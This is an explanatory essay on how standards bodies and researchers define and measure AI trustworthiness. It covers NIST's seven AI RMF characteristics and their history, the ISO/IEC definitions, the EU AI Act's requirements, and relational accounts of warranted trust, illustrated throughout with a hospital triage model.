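# Defining and Measuring the Trustworthiness of AI Systems, and Which Characteristics Belong on the List

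## The standard list of characteristics and where it came from

Governments, standards bodies and companies call artificial intelligence trustworthy when people have good reason to rely on it. Official documents on trustworthy AI usually list attributes for developers to work on, such as accuracy, safety, privacy and fairness. The standard list in the United States has seven entries. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and standards, published it in January 2023 in its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI systems. Researchers and officials still disagree about what the entries have in common, how some relate to each other, and whether the list is complete.

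### Four terms and an example

Suppose a hospital's emergency department installs a triage model. The model takes each arriving patient's age, pulse, blood pressure, temperature and main complaint, and returns an urgency level from 1 (see a doctor at once) to 5 (can wait). Its developer trained it on several years of the hospital's records. A nurse looks at the number and decides who goes in first.

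A person or group trusts something when they rely on it and accept being vulnerable to its failure. The nurse trusts the triage model if she or he acts on its number, knowing that a wrong number could hurt a patient. Trustworthiness is whatever makes the model deserve that trust. Trust can easily fail to match trustworthiness, as when a tired nurse trusts a bad model or a sceptical one ignores a good model. Writers disagree about what makes a system trustworthy. Some describe a set of properties that an engineer can check. Others start from the trust that particular people place in a system and ask whether the system merits it. A third group looks to the institutions around the system and the level of risk that a society will accept.

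A characteristic is a named attribute that, according to those who put it on a list, contributes to trustworthiness. One example is accuracy, which for the triage model means how closely its urgency levels match the levels patients really needed. The hospital can estimate this from a file of past cases. A principle is a broader social norm, such as accountability, which requires somebody to answer for the mistake if the model sends a man with a heart attack to the back of the queue. Past cases would not show whether the hospital meets that norm. The distinction between the two terms is not sharp, and NIST reclassified three items while writing the framework.

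### The request for information of July 2021

Congress had directed NIST to develop a voluntary framework for managing the risks of AI. The agency began the public process on 29 July 2021 with a request for information in the Federal Register (2021), the US government's official journal. The request conceded that defining trustworthiness in a testable way "remains a work in progress". It named eight characteristics: accuracy, reliability, robustness, safety, security (with "resilience" in brackets after it), privacy, explainability and interpretability (counted as one), and the mitigation of harmful bias. NIST grouped harmful uses of AI with the last of these, which is an awkward fit because misuse is something people do with a system. It listed transparency, fairness and accountability separately, as principles.

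NIST asked the public how organisations defined and managed these items, and whether important characteristics or principles were missing. It also announced that the framework would be a "living document" and that some aspects of trustworthiness might not be mature enough for the first edition, so it meant the list to be provisional from the start. Another aim in the notice was to produce agreed definitions, including definitions of trust and trustworthiness, but NIST only partly achieved this. In the chapter on trustworthiness in version 1.0, it defines most of the individual characteristics with some care, but says little about trustworthiness as a whole beyond calling it "a social concept that ranges across a spectrum".

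The public initially had three weeks to reply. NIST (2021) then extended the deadline to 15 September and received 106 responses. The agency discussed them at a workshop that opened on 19 October, for which NIST (2021) also posted a draft taxonomy of AI risk. A concept paper followed in December.

### Two drafts in 2022

The initial draft of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (17 March 2022) sorted twelve items into three classes. The technical characteristics were accuracy, reliability, robustness, and "resilience or ML security" (ML is machine learning). NIST grouped these together on the grounds that designers and developers control them directly and can measure them with standard methods. The socio-technical characteristics were explainability, interpretability, privacy, safety and the management of bias. These concern how people use and perceive a system, and NIST held that no automated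 process could yet measure them, so people would have to choose the metrics and thresholds. The third class, guiding principles, contained fairness, accountability and transparency, which express what a society values and which policymakers can turn into more specific requirements.

An engineer might expect to find safety next to reliability, but the triage model suggests why NIST put it in the middle class. The hospital can count how often the model assigns too low an urgency, but it needs more than statistics to decide how many such errors to tolerate in exchange for shorter queues. The same is true of setting a threshold for accuracy, however. NIST wrote in the same draft that the acceptable threshold depends heavily on context, which blurred the distinction it was drawing.

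Some of the definitions in March were quite unlike the later ones. NIST described accuracy as the degree to which a model correctly captures a relationship in its training data, and reliability as producing the same results consistently, within acceptable statistical error. Suppose that doctors at the hospital had for years underrated chest pain in women, and that the records reflect this. A triage model that learned the pattern faithfully would come out as accurate under the March wording, and as reliable too if it repeated the mistake every time. Version 1.0 has a better definition, on which accuracy is closeness to the true values or to values that people accept as true. (The hospital still has to find out what the true values were, and its own records are the obvious place to look.)

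NIST collected public comments on both drafts. Chris McClean, who annotated them for the technology consultancy Avanade, doubted that some of the entries were characteristics. In his notes on NIST's initial draft he called privacy "an outcome, not a characteristic", since people expect a system to respect their privacy, not to be private. He also objected to NIST's claim that trustworthiness and risk are inversely related. He wrote that an organisation can raise trust just by communicating better, and that a riskier technology such as a driverless car ought to need more trustworthiness. The first point confuses trust with trustworthiness, because better communication by itself changes people's attitude, not the system. The second is about how much trustworthiness a use requires, and NIST could accept it without giving up its claim. Still, in version 1.0 NIST made the weaker statement that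 approaches which enhance trustworthiness *can* reduce risk.

The second draft of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), issued on 18 August, replaced the three classes with seven characteristics, nearly the same as the final ones, with fairness third. McClean's objection to this draft was that "accountable" does not describe a system, because only a person or an organisation can take blame or face a penalty. This seems right, and it means that not everything on the list can be checked by inspecting the system. If accountability belongs to the hospital, inspecting the triage model will not reveal it. NIST kept the entry, but version 1.0 added that accountability and transparency also relate to a system's external setting, which partly addresses McClean's point.

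The table traces each item from the request for information to the published framework.

| July 2021 | March 2022 | January 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Technical | Part of "valid and reliable" |
| Robustness | Technical | Part of "valid and reliable" |
| Reliability | Technical | Part of "valid and reliable" |
| Security (resilience) | Technical | Secure and resilient |
| Safety | Socio-technical | Safe |
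| Explainability and interpretability | Socio-technical, as two items | Explainable and interpretable |
| Privacy | Socio-technical | Privacy-enhanced |
| Mitigation of harmful bias | Socio-technical | Part of "fair with harmful bias managed" |
| Fairness (principle) | Guiding principle | Part of "fair with harmful bias managed" |
| Transparency and accountability (principles) | Guiding principles | Accountable and transparent |

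The former principles became characteristics, and accuracy and robustness were no longer listed separately. NIST also changed its position on measurement. In March it had called for human judgement about metrics and thresholds only for characteristics in the socio-technical class. In version 1.0, NIST applies a very similar sentence to all seven characteristics and describes them all as socio-technical.

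The final text also differs from the August draft in a few smaller ways. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NIST Releases Second Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* (2022) records the August definition of safety, under which a system should not cause "physical or psychological harm". The definition in version 1.0 omits those words, although "health" could be read to include mental health. By January, NIST had also changed its statement that tradeoffs among the characteristics are "always" involved to say "usually", and had moved fairness from third place to last on the list.

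### The seven characteristics

NIST released version 1.0 of the framework on 26 January 2023, after about 18 months of work. More than 240 organisations contributed, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page. The definitions below condense those in the framework's third chapter, NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023).

- Valid and reliable: objective evidence confirms that the system meets the requirements of its intended use, and it keeps performing as required, without failure, for a given time under given conditions.
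- Safe: under defined conditions, the system does not lead to a state that endangers life, health, property or the environment.
- Secure and resilient: the system has protection against unauthorised access and use, and it can withstand unexpected events or changes, or at least degrade gracefully.
- Accountable and transparent: people who deal with the system can obtain information about it and its outputs, and someone answers for the outcomes.
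- Explainable and interpretable: people can get an account of the mechanism behind an output, and can grasp what the output means given the system's purpose.
- Privacy-enhanced: the system's design respects norms that protect human autonomy, identity and dignity, such as freedom from intrusion and control over one's own data.
- Fair with harmful bias managed: those responsible for the system attend to equality and equity by dealing with harmful bias and discrimination.

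The first entry includes accuracy and robustness, which both contribute to validity. Robustness is the ability to maintain performance in a variety of circumstances, including unanticipated ones. For the triage model, these might be a heatwave, a new disease, or a sister hospital whose patients are much older. NIST adds that in an unexpected setting, a robust system should also behave in ways that minimise harm to people. It also notes that accuracy and robustness can be in tension.

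NIST separates three easily confused terms by the question each helps answer. Transparency concerns *what* happened in the system, explainability *how* it reached a decision, and interpretability *why* it did so and what the decision means to the user. In the hospital, a log entry might show that the model gave a patient level 4 at 21:40. An explanation would add that a normal pulse and a low temperature led to the result. The nurse also needs to know that level 4 means the patient can safely wait an hour, not that the patient is well.

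The fairness entry covers more than statistical tests. NIST distinguishes three kinds of bias: systemic bias, which can be present in datasets, institutions and society at large; computational and statistical bias, which often results from unrepresentative samples; and human-cognitive bias, which affects how people interpret a system's output. All three can occur without intent to discriminate. Removing them may not make a system fair. For example, a triage model could be equally accurate for every ethnic group, but patients might have to enter their complaint on a tablet that a blind person can't use.

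The definitions vary in precision. For reliability, accuracy, robustness, safety and resilience, NIST drew on a 2022 vocabulary from the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, and the wording suggests what a tester might look for. For privacy and fairness, NIST describes norms, and it warns that perceptions of fairness differ between cultures. The chapter does not define accountability separately (the last clause of that entry above follows the March draft). So the definitions still reflect much of the old division between technical and socio-technical items, even though NIST had removed it from the list. The main exception is safety, which began in the socio-technical class and ended with an engineering definition.

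### How the seven fit together

NIST's diagram of the seven characteristics shows "valid and reliable" as the base on which the others rest, and NIST describes it in the caption as a necessary condition of trustworthiness. If the triage model's urgency levels are no better than chance, the nurse has no reason to rely on it, however well it handles security and privacy. Validity and reliability are not sufficient, though, because a model that assigns urgency levels accurately might still leak medical records.

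On NIST's account, a system cannot be trustworthy without the base, but it can have other characteristics on the list without being accurate. NIST describes undesirable systems that are inaccurate but secure, privacy-enhanced and transparent. The picture of a base could therefore mislead, because it suggests that the upper boxes cannot stand without the lower one.

"Accountable and transparent" is a vertical box because it relates to all the others. The reasoning in the text is largely that transparency provides evidence about the other characteristics. A transparent system may be inaccurate, insecure or unfair, but it is hard to determine whether an opaque system has the other characteristics, and harder to keep checking as the system changes. Accountability also requires transparency, since a patient who wants redress for a wrong urgency level must first be able to learn that a model assigned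 it.

NIST also states that trustworthiness is only as strong as its weakest characteristics, and it is less clear how this fits with the diagram. Taken literally, it makes every characteristic necessary, so the base of the diagram would lose its special status. But NIST also writes that the seven characteristics rarely all apply in one setting. One interpretation that reconciles these statements is that validity and reliability matter in every use, while each of the others can be a weak point only where the context makes it relevant. NIST does not spell this out. Privacy, for example, matters a good deal for the triage model but hardly at all for a model that predicts the wear on a lift cable.

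The framework also contains no score or pass mark. NIST leaves the metrics and thresholds to human judgement, and says that analysis can reveal a tradeoff between characteristics without showing how to resolve it. In the initial draft, NIST cautioned that the framework is not a checklist and that nobody should use it to certify an AI system.

### The revision

Version 1.0 is still the current edition, and NIST continues to build on it. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page lists a July 2024 profile for generative AI and an April 2026 concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure (a profile applies the framework to a particular technology or sector). In August 2026, NIST also released a draft for comment, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, which responds to the AI RMF's call for a method of testing and evaluation.

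NIST is revising the framework, according to the notice at the head of its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). The revision is partly a response to political instruction. According to the same notice, the White House's AI Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025, tasked the agency with removing references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. As of early December 2026, NIST appears to have published no draft of the revised version.

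The new version may arrive under a different name. On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", or "SI", though legal definitions remain unchanged for now (Dickey, *AI by any other name?*). Some agencies still write "AI" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). NIST uses both terms. In November it announced a draft "SI Report" on attacks against machine learning (NIST, 2026), while its retitled topic page, *Super intelligence* (NIST, 2017), still links to the "AI Risk Management Framework".

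It is unclear whether fairness will survive the revision. Misinformation and climate change do not come up in the chapter on the seven characteristics, so the instruction affects that chapter mainly through the word "equity". NIST uses it in defining fairness, which it says includes "concerns for equality and equity". If NIST reads the instruction narrowly, it could delete the word and keep fairness as a characteristic concerned with harmful bias and discrimination. If it reads the instruction broadly, it might remove the entire entry or reduce it to a technical requirement about statistical bias, which would then fit under "valid and reliable". NIST has not indicated which reading it will follow. For now, the posted text still contains all seven characteristics, under a banner announcing the update.

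## Trustworthiness as a set of checkable properties

NIST took five of its definitions from ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness* (2022), an international vocabulary better known as TS 5723. The vocabulary also has a one-sentence definition of trustworthiness itself, which NIST's chapter lacks: the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". This definition reflects the view that a system is trustworthy if somebody can show that it has certain properties. Standards bodies tend to hold this view, and it is the easiest one to write into a law.

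According to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026), the joint ISO and IEC committee for information technology, an advisory group proposed the wording in 2019 after collecting material on trustworthiness and looking for common elements. Nearly the same sentence appears in ISO/IEC 22989, the international standard for AI terminology. CEN, a European standards body, adopted that standard, *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (ISO/IEC, 2023), without changes in June 2023.

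### Stakeholders, expectations and evidence

ISO/IEC 22989 defines a stakeholder as anyone who can affect a decision or activity, is affected by it, or believes they are. (Holistic AI, an AI governance company, quotes the full wording.) For the triage model, stakeholders include the nurse, the patients, the hospital's managers, the developer and the regulator. The definition also makes trustworthiness relative to particular people and a particular use, so the same model could be trustworthy in a hospital for adults but not in a children's hospital.

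Under the ISO/IEC definition, the properties a trustworthy system needs depend on what people expect of it, and no property is required of every system. ISO/IEC add in a note that different characteristics apply depending on the context, the sector and the technology, and they introduce their list of 15 with the words "for instance". On this reading, accuracy and safety belong on a list because people commonly expect them of AI systems. The term also applies to organisations, so a patient could ask whether the hospital, as well as the model, is trustworthy.

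"Verifiable" is the most demanding term. ISO/IEC explain that it includes being measurable and demonstrable by objective evidence. Suppose patients expect the triage model not to send people with heart attacks to the back of the queue. That expectation is too vague to test, so the hospital requires the model to assign level 1 or 2 to at least 98% of patients whose heart attacks were later confirmed by doctors. It then runs a test that anyone with the case file can repeat, using 2,000 such cases that the developer never saw, and the model gets 1,972 (98.6%) right.

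The hospital has shown that the model meets the 98% requirement, but not that 98% is what patients expected, and some of them would presumably have asked for more. *What is Trustworthiness characteristics matrix?*, a working page of definitions kept by the ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42), notes that verification "only provides assurance that a product conforms to its specification". People decide how to translate expectations into a requirement before the test takes place.

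Somewhat oddly, the ISO/IEC definition also excludes a model that meets everyone's expectations if nobody can demonstrate that it does. A model that has never missed a heart attack would not count as trustworthy if the hospital kept no records. One could object that the model is trustworthy and people just don't know it, but the distinction hardly matters to the nurse, because without evidence she has no good reason to rely on the model.

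### The case for the view

Checkable properties keep trustworthiness apart from trust. A good salesman may win over the nurses, but he can't change the 98.6%.

Treating trustworthiness as a set of checkable properties suits the way people come to rely on technology, which is mostly through tests done by others. A nurse on a night shift can't evaluate a model, so somebody else has to do it beforehand and report the result in a form that she, her hospital and a court can use. Evidence about separate properties is also easier to apply in a new place than a reputation is. A second hospital can read the first one's test report, notice that its own patients are much older, and repeat only the tests that depend on age.

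Separate properties also help developers work out what to repair when something goes wrong. A developer can act on the finding that a model catches 91% of heart attacks in women and 99% in men, but not on the bare judgment that the model is untrustworthy. Contracts and laws need separate properties too, because they have to state what a supplier must deliver.

Finally, the view makes few assumptions. Engineers already judge lifts and pacemakers by their properties, without attributing goodwill to them, and a standards body can treat software the same way. Nor does the body need to claim that its list is complete, because failing a safety test is a reason not to rely on a system, whatever else the list omits. ISO/IEC give their shared vocabulary the modest purpose of letting stakeholders judge whether a product meets their expectations. An earlier overview of AI trustworthiness by ISO/IEC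 (2020) expressly leaves levels of trustworthiness out of its scope, so others have to decide how much is enough.

### How the lists compare

Besides NIST's seven characteristics and the 15 in TS 5723, three other lists have been influential. ISO/IEC 22989 gives 12 examples. The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI set out seven requirements in April 2019, after receiving more than 500 comments on a draft. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) places these under a broader standard that trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted five principles in the same year and updated them in 2024. OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* condenses them, describing trustworthy systems as those that respect human rights and are fair, transparent, explainable,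 robust, secure and safe. The OECD treats accountability as a separate principle.

In the table, "yes" means the item is an entry or part of an entry's title, and "within" means the document covers the item under another entry.

| Item | NIST | TS 5723 | ISO/IEC 22989 | EU expert group | OECD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Transparency | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
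| Safety | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with robustness | Yes, with robustness and security |
| Privacy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with data governance | Yes, with human rights |
| Security | Yes | Yes | Yes | Within robustness and safety | Yes |
| Reliability | Yes | Yes | Yes | Within robustness and safety | No |
| Resilience | Yes | Yes | Yes | Within robustness and safety | No |
| Robustness | Within valid and reliable | Yes | Defined, not listed | Yes | Yes |
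| Accuracy | Within valid and reliable | Yes | No | Within robustness and safety | No |
| Fairness | Yes | No | Defines bias only | Yes | Yes |
| Explainability | Yes | No | Defined, not listed | Within transparency | Yes |
| Human control or oversight | Within safe | Yes, as controllability | Defined, not listed | Yes | Within human rights |
| Availability, integrity | Within secure | Yes | Yes | Data integrity only | No |
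| Authenticity, quality, usability | No | Yes | Yes | Data quality only | No |
| Social and environmental wellbeing | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Accountability, transparency, safety, privacy and security appear in every list, if one counts the EU group's subheadings. Only NIST's list includes validity and interpretability, only TS 5723's includes controllability under that name, and only the OECD's includes the rule of law. Controllability resembles the EU's human oversight. A system is controllable if a person can intervene in how it works, while oversight also requires a person to be watching.

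Most surprisingly, neither ISO/IEC list contains fairness or explainability, which the other three lists all include. Part of the reason must be that TS 5723 covers information technology in general. Several of its entries, such as authenticity and availability, come from information security, where the usual concern is an intruder. A triage model could meet the criteria for authenticity, availability and integrity and still serve one ethnic group worse than another. Another ISO/IEC list, a quality model for AI systems (ISO/IEC, 2023), includes user controllability and functional adaptability.

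### The same word with different meanings

Standards can use the same word for a property but set different tests for it. ISO/IEC 22989 defines a robust system as one that maintains its performance under "any circumstances". No system meets that definition. TS 5723 changes "any" to "a variety of", which a real system can achieve, but it doesn't specify how varied the tested circumstances must be.

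Definitions of resilience differ more. In ISO/IEC 22989 it means recovering quickly after an incident, while in TS 5723 it means maintaining functions and structure through a change, and degrading gracefully where necessary. Suppose the triage model crashes without warning and is back within two minutes. It looks resilient under ISO/IEC 22989, but a tester using TS 5723 could reasonably fail it because it didn't degrade gracefully. TS 5723 also gives two definitions each for reliability, integrity and transparency, depending on the domain, and safety has several meanings too.

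Explainability is probably the property with the least consistent definition. NIST uses "explainability" for *how* a system reached a decision and "interpretability" for *why*. ISO/IEC 22989 states in a note that explainability is meant to answer "Why?". A technical report on software testing, also quoted on the subcommittee's page, uses "interpretability" for how the underlying technology works, which is close to what NIST calls explainability. A hospital that asked a supplier for "an explainable system" might get one that fits any of these definitions.

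The standards bodies know that their definitions conflict. The subcommittee built its page to sort out such relationships, and ISO/IEC JTC 1 reports that in 2026 the working group behind TS 5723 set up a subgroup to look for gaps between the vocabularies of its own projects. The group's more general standard on trustworthiness, ISO/IEC 31303, had reached the draft ballot stage by October. These clashes are more a nuisance than a refutation of the view, because a tester who names the definition used can still produce a result that others can check. A certificate that said only "resilient", without naming a definition, would mean little.

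### From a list to a legal obligation

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, goes furthest in turning such lists into duties. It doesn't define trustworthiness. Instead it requires certain properties and procedures of high-risk systems, a category that includes triage systems for emergency patients. The requirements are mainly in Articles 9 to 15:

- Article 9 requires a risk management process for health, safety and fundamental rights.
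- Article 10 covers data governance, including a search for bias in the data, and so carries part of fairness.
- Articles 11 and 12 require technical documentation and automatic logs, without which it would be hard to hold anyone accountable.
- Article 13 requires transparency towards the deployer, in this case the hospital, which must be able to interpret the output.
- Article 14 requires human oversight.
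- Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

Most of the expert group's seven requirements are recognisable in the Act. The EU's data protection law largely covers privacy. Environmental wellbeing is not a binding requirement for high-risk systems, but the Act encourages voluntary codes of conduct for it.

Article 15 sets no numerical thresholds. The developer's instructions for the hospital must state the model's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it, but the Act doesn't specify whether detecting 98% of heart attacks is enough. Harmonised standards are supposed to fill in such details. The Commission requests these European standards from CEN and its electrotechnical counterpart, CENELEC, then publishes references to them in the EU's Official Journal. A developer who follows one gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities presume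 the system meets the requirements the standard covers. The developer may show compliance in another way, but without that presumption.

A joint committee of the two bodies, JTC 21, is writing the standards. Its planned trustworthiness framework (prEN 18229) has one part on logging, transparency and human oversight and another on accuracy and robustness. Other drafts cover risk management, datasets, bias and cybersecurity. The accuracy standard can hardly set a single pass mark, because it has to cover uses as different as triage, recruitment and credit scoring. It can specify how to choose a metric, what test data to use and what to document, but developers will probably still have to set many of the thresholds.

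The standards are well behind schedule. The Commission requested them in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and the extended one of August 2025. The missing standards were one reason the EU amended the Act in 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules. These rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

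By late October 2026 one harmonised standard was ready, EN 18286. The Commission announced it on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). It is the first standard to give a presumption of conformity for high-risk AI, and it covers quality management, or how a developer organises its work. Standards on the accuracy and robustness of the AI system itself are still in preparation. This order is understandable, because standards bodies have written quality management standards for decades and have much less experience with testing AI. But it also suggests that the checkable properties are harder to check than the lists imply.

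By October, the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. It refers developers to a code of practice instead, but according to the European Parliament briefing, the code cannot give the same presumption.

### Policy documents and research papers

Regulators rely on researchers for tests of trustworthiness, so it matters whether the two groups use terms for it in the same way. In *Trust Issues*, Toney-Wails, Curlee and Probasco (2024) compared ten policy documents from Australia, Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States with research papers from 2010 to 2021. They annotated the policy documents by hand. To select the papers, they used a classifier to find 2.3 million AI publications, then kept the 322,209 (about one in seven) whose title or abstract contained at least one term from a set based on NIST's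 list.

The policy documents consistently used six terms: accountability, explainability, fairness, privacy, security and transparency. Researchers mostly wrote about other properties. In 2021, 14,812 papers mentioned reliability and 276 mentioned accountability, the rarest term in research but among the most frequent in policy.

Toney-Wails and colleagues then examined the 50 most cited papers of 2021 for each of 13 terms, to see whether they used the term as NIST does. The vast majority of the privacy papers did, compared with just over half of the reliability papers and only a few of the security papers. About a third of the reliability papers were about using AI to make something else reliable, such as a tunnel-boring machine. Nearly two thirds of the bias papers used the word in its technical sense, as in "inductive bias", the assumptions that allow a model to generalise from its data.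 Most of the accountability papers discussed the idea or its importance without proposing a way to achieve it.

The policy documents also differ from one another on fairness. The Canadian ones treat it as a matter of procedure, with an impartial decision-maker, a right to be heard and a right to be given reasons for the decision, while those from the other four countries concentrate on discrimination.

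Toney-Wails and colleagues conclude that the differences are small enough to overcome. This seems right for differences in definitions but less so for differences in research effort. If everyone adopted NIST's meaning of accountability, there would still be few methods for checking it. The counts also exaggerate the contrast somewhat, because "reliable" is an everyday word in abstracts ("our method produces reliable results") and "accountable" is not.

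The data end in 2021, before chatbots became popular, but a more recent review found a similar pattern. In *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues searched the papers of two AI ethics conferences from 2018 to 2025 and analysed 43 that measured or modelled trustworthiness. They found that even at these conferences, researchers often favoured technical precision over social and ethical considerations. However, leaving out papers that only discussed trustworthiness probably tilted the sample towards technical work.

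### Whose expectations count

The differences between the lists lead to a more basic problem with the definition, which treats stakeholders' expectations as if they were all the same. In the triage example, managers may expect shorter queues, while a patient with chest pain expects the model to err on the side of caution, which makes the queues longer. ISO/IEC don't say whose expectations take priority, and they don't require expectations to be reasonable. People who are used to waiting eight hours and seeing a tired doctor may expect very little, and a mediocre model would then verifiably meet their expectations.

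Somebody has to choose which expectations go on a list. The advisory group behind the ISO/IEC definition held seven online meetings, with a little over 20 participants on average, and one hybrid meeting with 17 people in person and seven online. The working group that succeeded it is larger, with 124 members from 20 countries by ISO/IEC JTC 1's count. Kenya is the only African country among them, and none is in Latin America. Apart from other ISO and IEC committees, only the European Commission and the World Economic Forum have liaison representatives in the group. National delegations may include people who speak for patients or consumers, but no patient or consumer organisation has its own representative.

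The same concern applies to the European standards, where it matters more. On 27 November 2026 the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to make the development of harmonised AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

Mehrotra and colleagues call trustworthiness a contested concept "shaped by those with the power to define it". *The epistemologies of trust* (2026), a paper based on discussions among institute leaders at George Washington University, attributes the lack of an agreed definition to four different worldviews rather than a technical gap. If so, more work on vocabulary will not produce one. But discussions at one university are weak evidence for such a general claim, and the five items found on every list show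 that people with different outlooks can agree on a good deal.

Defenders reply that the lists are only starting points. ISO/IEC wrote "for instance" and made the choice of characteristics depend on context. NIST likewise wants a broad set of interested parties to inform the decision to deploy a system. A hospital would keep accuracy, safety, fairness and availability, add usability because nurses have ten seconds to read the screen, and give little attention to the rest. Another organisation would choose differently, so on this view two lists can differ without contradicting each other.

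This reply deals well with the differences between the lists, but less well with who chooses. It leaves the choice to whoever does the tailoring, usually the developer or the buyer, and both benefit from setting expectations that the system already meets. The AI Act limits their freedom by making certain headings compulsory, but for most uses in Annex III, including triage, the developer carries out the conformity assessment without an outside body. The 98% figure matters because of what patients expect, yet patients may have had no say in setting it.

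## Trustworthiness as deserving the trust that people place in a system

Many philosophers and researchers who study how people use computers hold that a system is trustworthy only to a particular person for a particular task, not in general. The 98.6% test result gives a nurse a reason to rely on the triage model when a patient comes in with chest pain, but it gives a bed manager no reason to rely on the model when deciding how many wards to open tomorrow.

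The ISO/IEC definition already allows for this. In the relational view, it also matters what a person's trust is based on. Suppose the supplier has filed the test report but nobody on the ward has read it. Some nurses ignore the model, and others follow it because the screen looks professional. Those who ignore it lose the benefit of a good model, and those who follow it will keep doing so even if an update makes it worse. Patients can be harmed either way, but a checklist of the model's properties wouldn't show why, because the model would score the same in both cases.

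### Commitments and warranted trust

Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues give the most exact version of this view in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2021). On their account, a person can trust a system only if she thinks that relying on it could lead to something bad. Someone who asks a chatbot a question he can already answer runs no risk, so he has nothing to trust it with. The purpose of trust is to anticipate how the system will behave when there is a risk.

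That leaves open which behaviour the person anticipates. Jacovi and colleagues show that "correct answers" is too vague, using the example of a model that does no better than a coin toss on a two-way choice. Suppose an explanation reveals that this model is usually right about one group of loan applicants and usually wrong about the rest. Its overall accuracy is the same as before, but a loan officer can now sensibly trust it for that one group. Jacovi and colleagues therefore require an explicit "contract", meaning a commitment, not necessarily a legal one, about what the system will do in a given context. Each of the seven requirements of the EU's expert group could supply such a contract, for example a commitment to keep data private.

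Their definitions then follow quickly:

- A model is trustworthy to a contract if it is capable of keeping it.
- A person trusts the model with that contract if she perceives it as trustworthy in this sense and accepts being vulnerable to what it does.
- Her trust is warranted if the model's actual trustworthiness causes it. Otherwise it is unwarranted.
- She distrusts the model if she perceives it as unable to keep the contract and therefore refuses to be vulnerable to it. Her distrust is warranted if a real inability causes it.

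Under the causal test, a person's trust in a model is warranted if changing the model's ability to keep the contract would change that trust.

A model's ability can affect a person's trust in two ways. She may follow the model's reasoning and find that it matches her idea of good reasoning, which Jacovi and colleagues call intrinsic trust. Or she may judge the model by its behaviour, using test results, its record in use or an expert's opinion. They call this extrinsic trust and point out that it is trust in the evaluation. Extrinsic trust fails if the test cases differ from the cases she will meet.

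Their definition of a trustworthy model concerns only the model, and the standards bodies could accept it with little change. The two views are therefore more similar than they seem, but the standards lack any account of when trust is warranted.

### One model and three users

One possible contract for the triage model is that it will assign level 1 or 2 to at least 98% of the adults who come to this emergency department with a heart attack. The tests suggest that the model can meet it.

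A senior nurse's trust in the model is warranted. She has read the test report and receives a monthly count of the confirmed heart attacks that the model ranked too low. When it gives level 4 to a woman with back pain, the nurse lets her wait, knowing that the model could be wrong. If an update cut the detection rate to 85%, the monthly count would rise and the nurse would stop relying on the levels the model assigns.

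A locum doctor trusts the model because it has a well-designed screen and comes with the hospital's official software. He would act the same way if the supplier secretly swapped in the 85% version, so his trust is unwarranted, even though the model meets its contract and nobody has come to harm. Jacovi and colleagues note that a good interface and a good model often go together because a large budget pays for both, but the interface does not make the model accurate. They cite a case in which an interface raised doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly improving their accuracy.

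A consultant distrusts the model because another company's product once missed a heart attack in one of her patients, so she herself examines everyone the model assigns to level 4 or 5. Her distrust is unwarranted because no failing of this model caused it. She sees 60 such patients a day for five minutes each, which takes five hours.

The causal test requires trust to keep responding to changes in the model. If the monthly count stopped arriving and the senior nurse kept relying on a two-year-old report, later changes in the model could no longer affect her trust, and she would be in much the same position as the locum. Passing the test is also different from having good evidence. According to *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025), philosophers distinguish well-grounded trust, which fits what the trusted party can do, from justified trust, which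 has good evidence behind it. A nurse who trusts a bad model because of a skilfully forged test report has justified trust that isn't well grounded, while the locum's trust is well grounded by luck but not justified.

### Older models of trust

Jacovi and colleagues adapted ideas that long predate today's AI. In 1995 the management scholars Mayer, Davis and Schoorman published a model of trust between people in organisations. *Never trust, always verify* (Tidjon and Khomh, 2022) restates the model's definition of trust: a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, expecting that party to do something important to the person who trusts, whether or not that person can monitor that party. This willingness depends on beliefs about the other party's ability (its skills in the relevant domain), benevolence (its wish to do the person good) and integrity (its adherence to principles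 the person shares).

A patient might trust a human triage nurse because she is experienced, wishes the patient well and would not let a friend jump the queue. A triage model can match and perhaps exceed her ability, but it doesn't wish anyone well. Jacovi and colleagues keep the vulnerability of the person who trusts in their definition of trust, but replace goodwill with a contract.

Lee and See applied the idea of trust to machines in *Trust in Automation* (2004). They argued that designers should aim for appropriate reliance, which sometimes means less trust. Their central concept is calibration, the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do. Too much trust leads to misuse and too little to disuse. They also separated trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (Benk, Kerstan and colleagues, 2024) explains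 that either can occur without the other. For example, a nurse whose hospital requires her to follow a system's output relies on it whether or not she trusts it.

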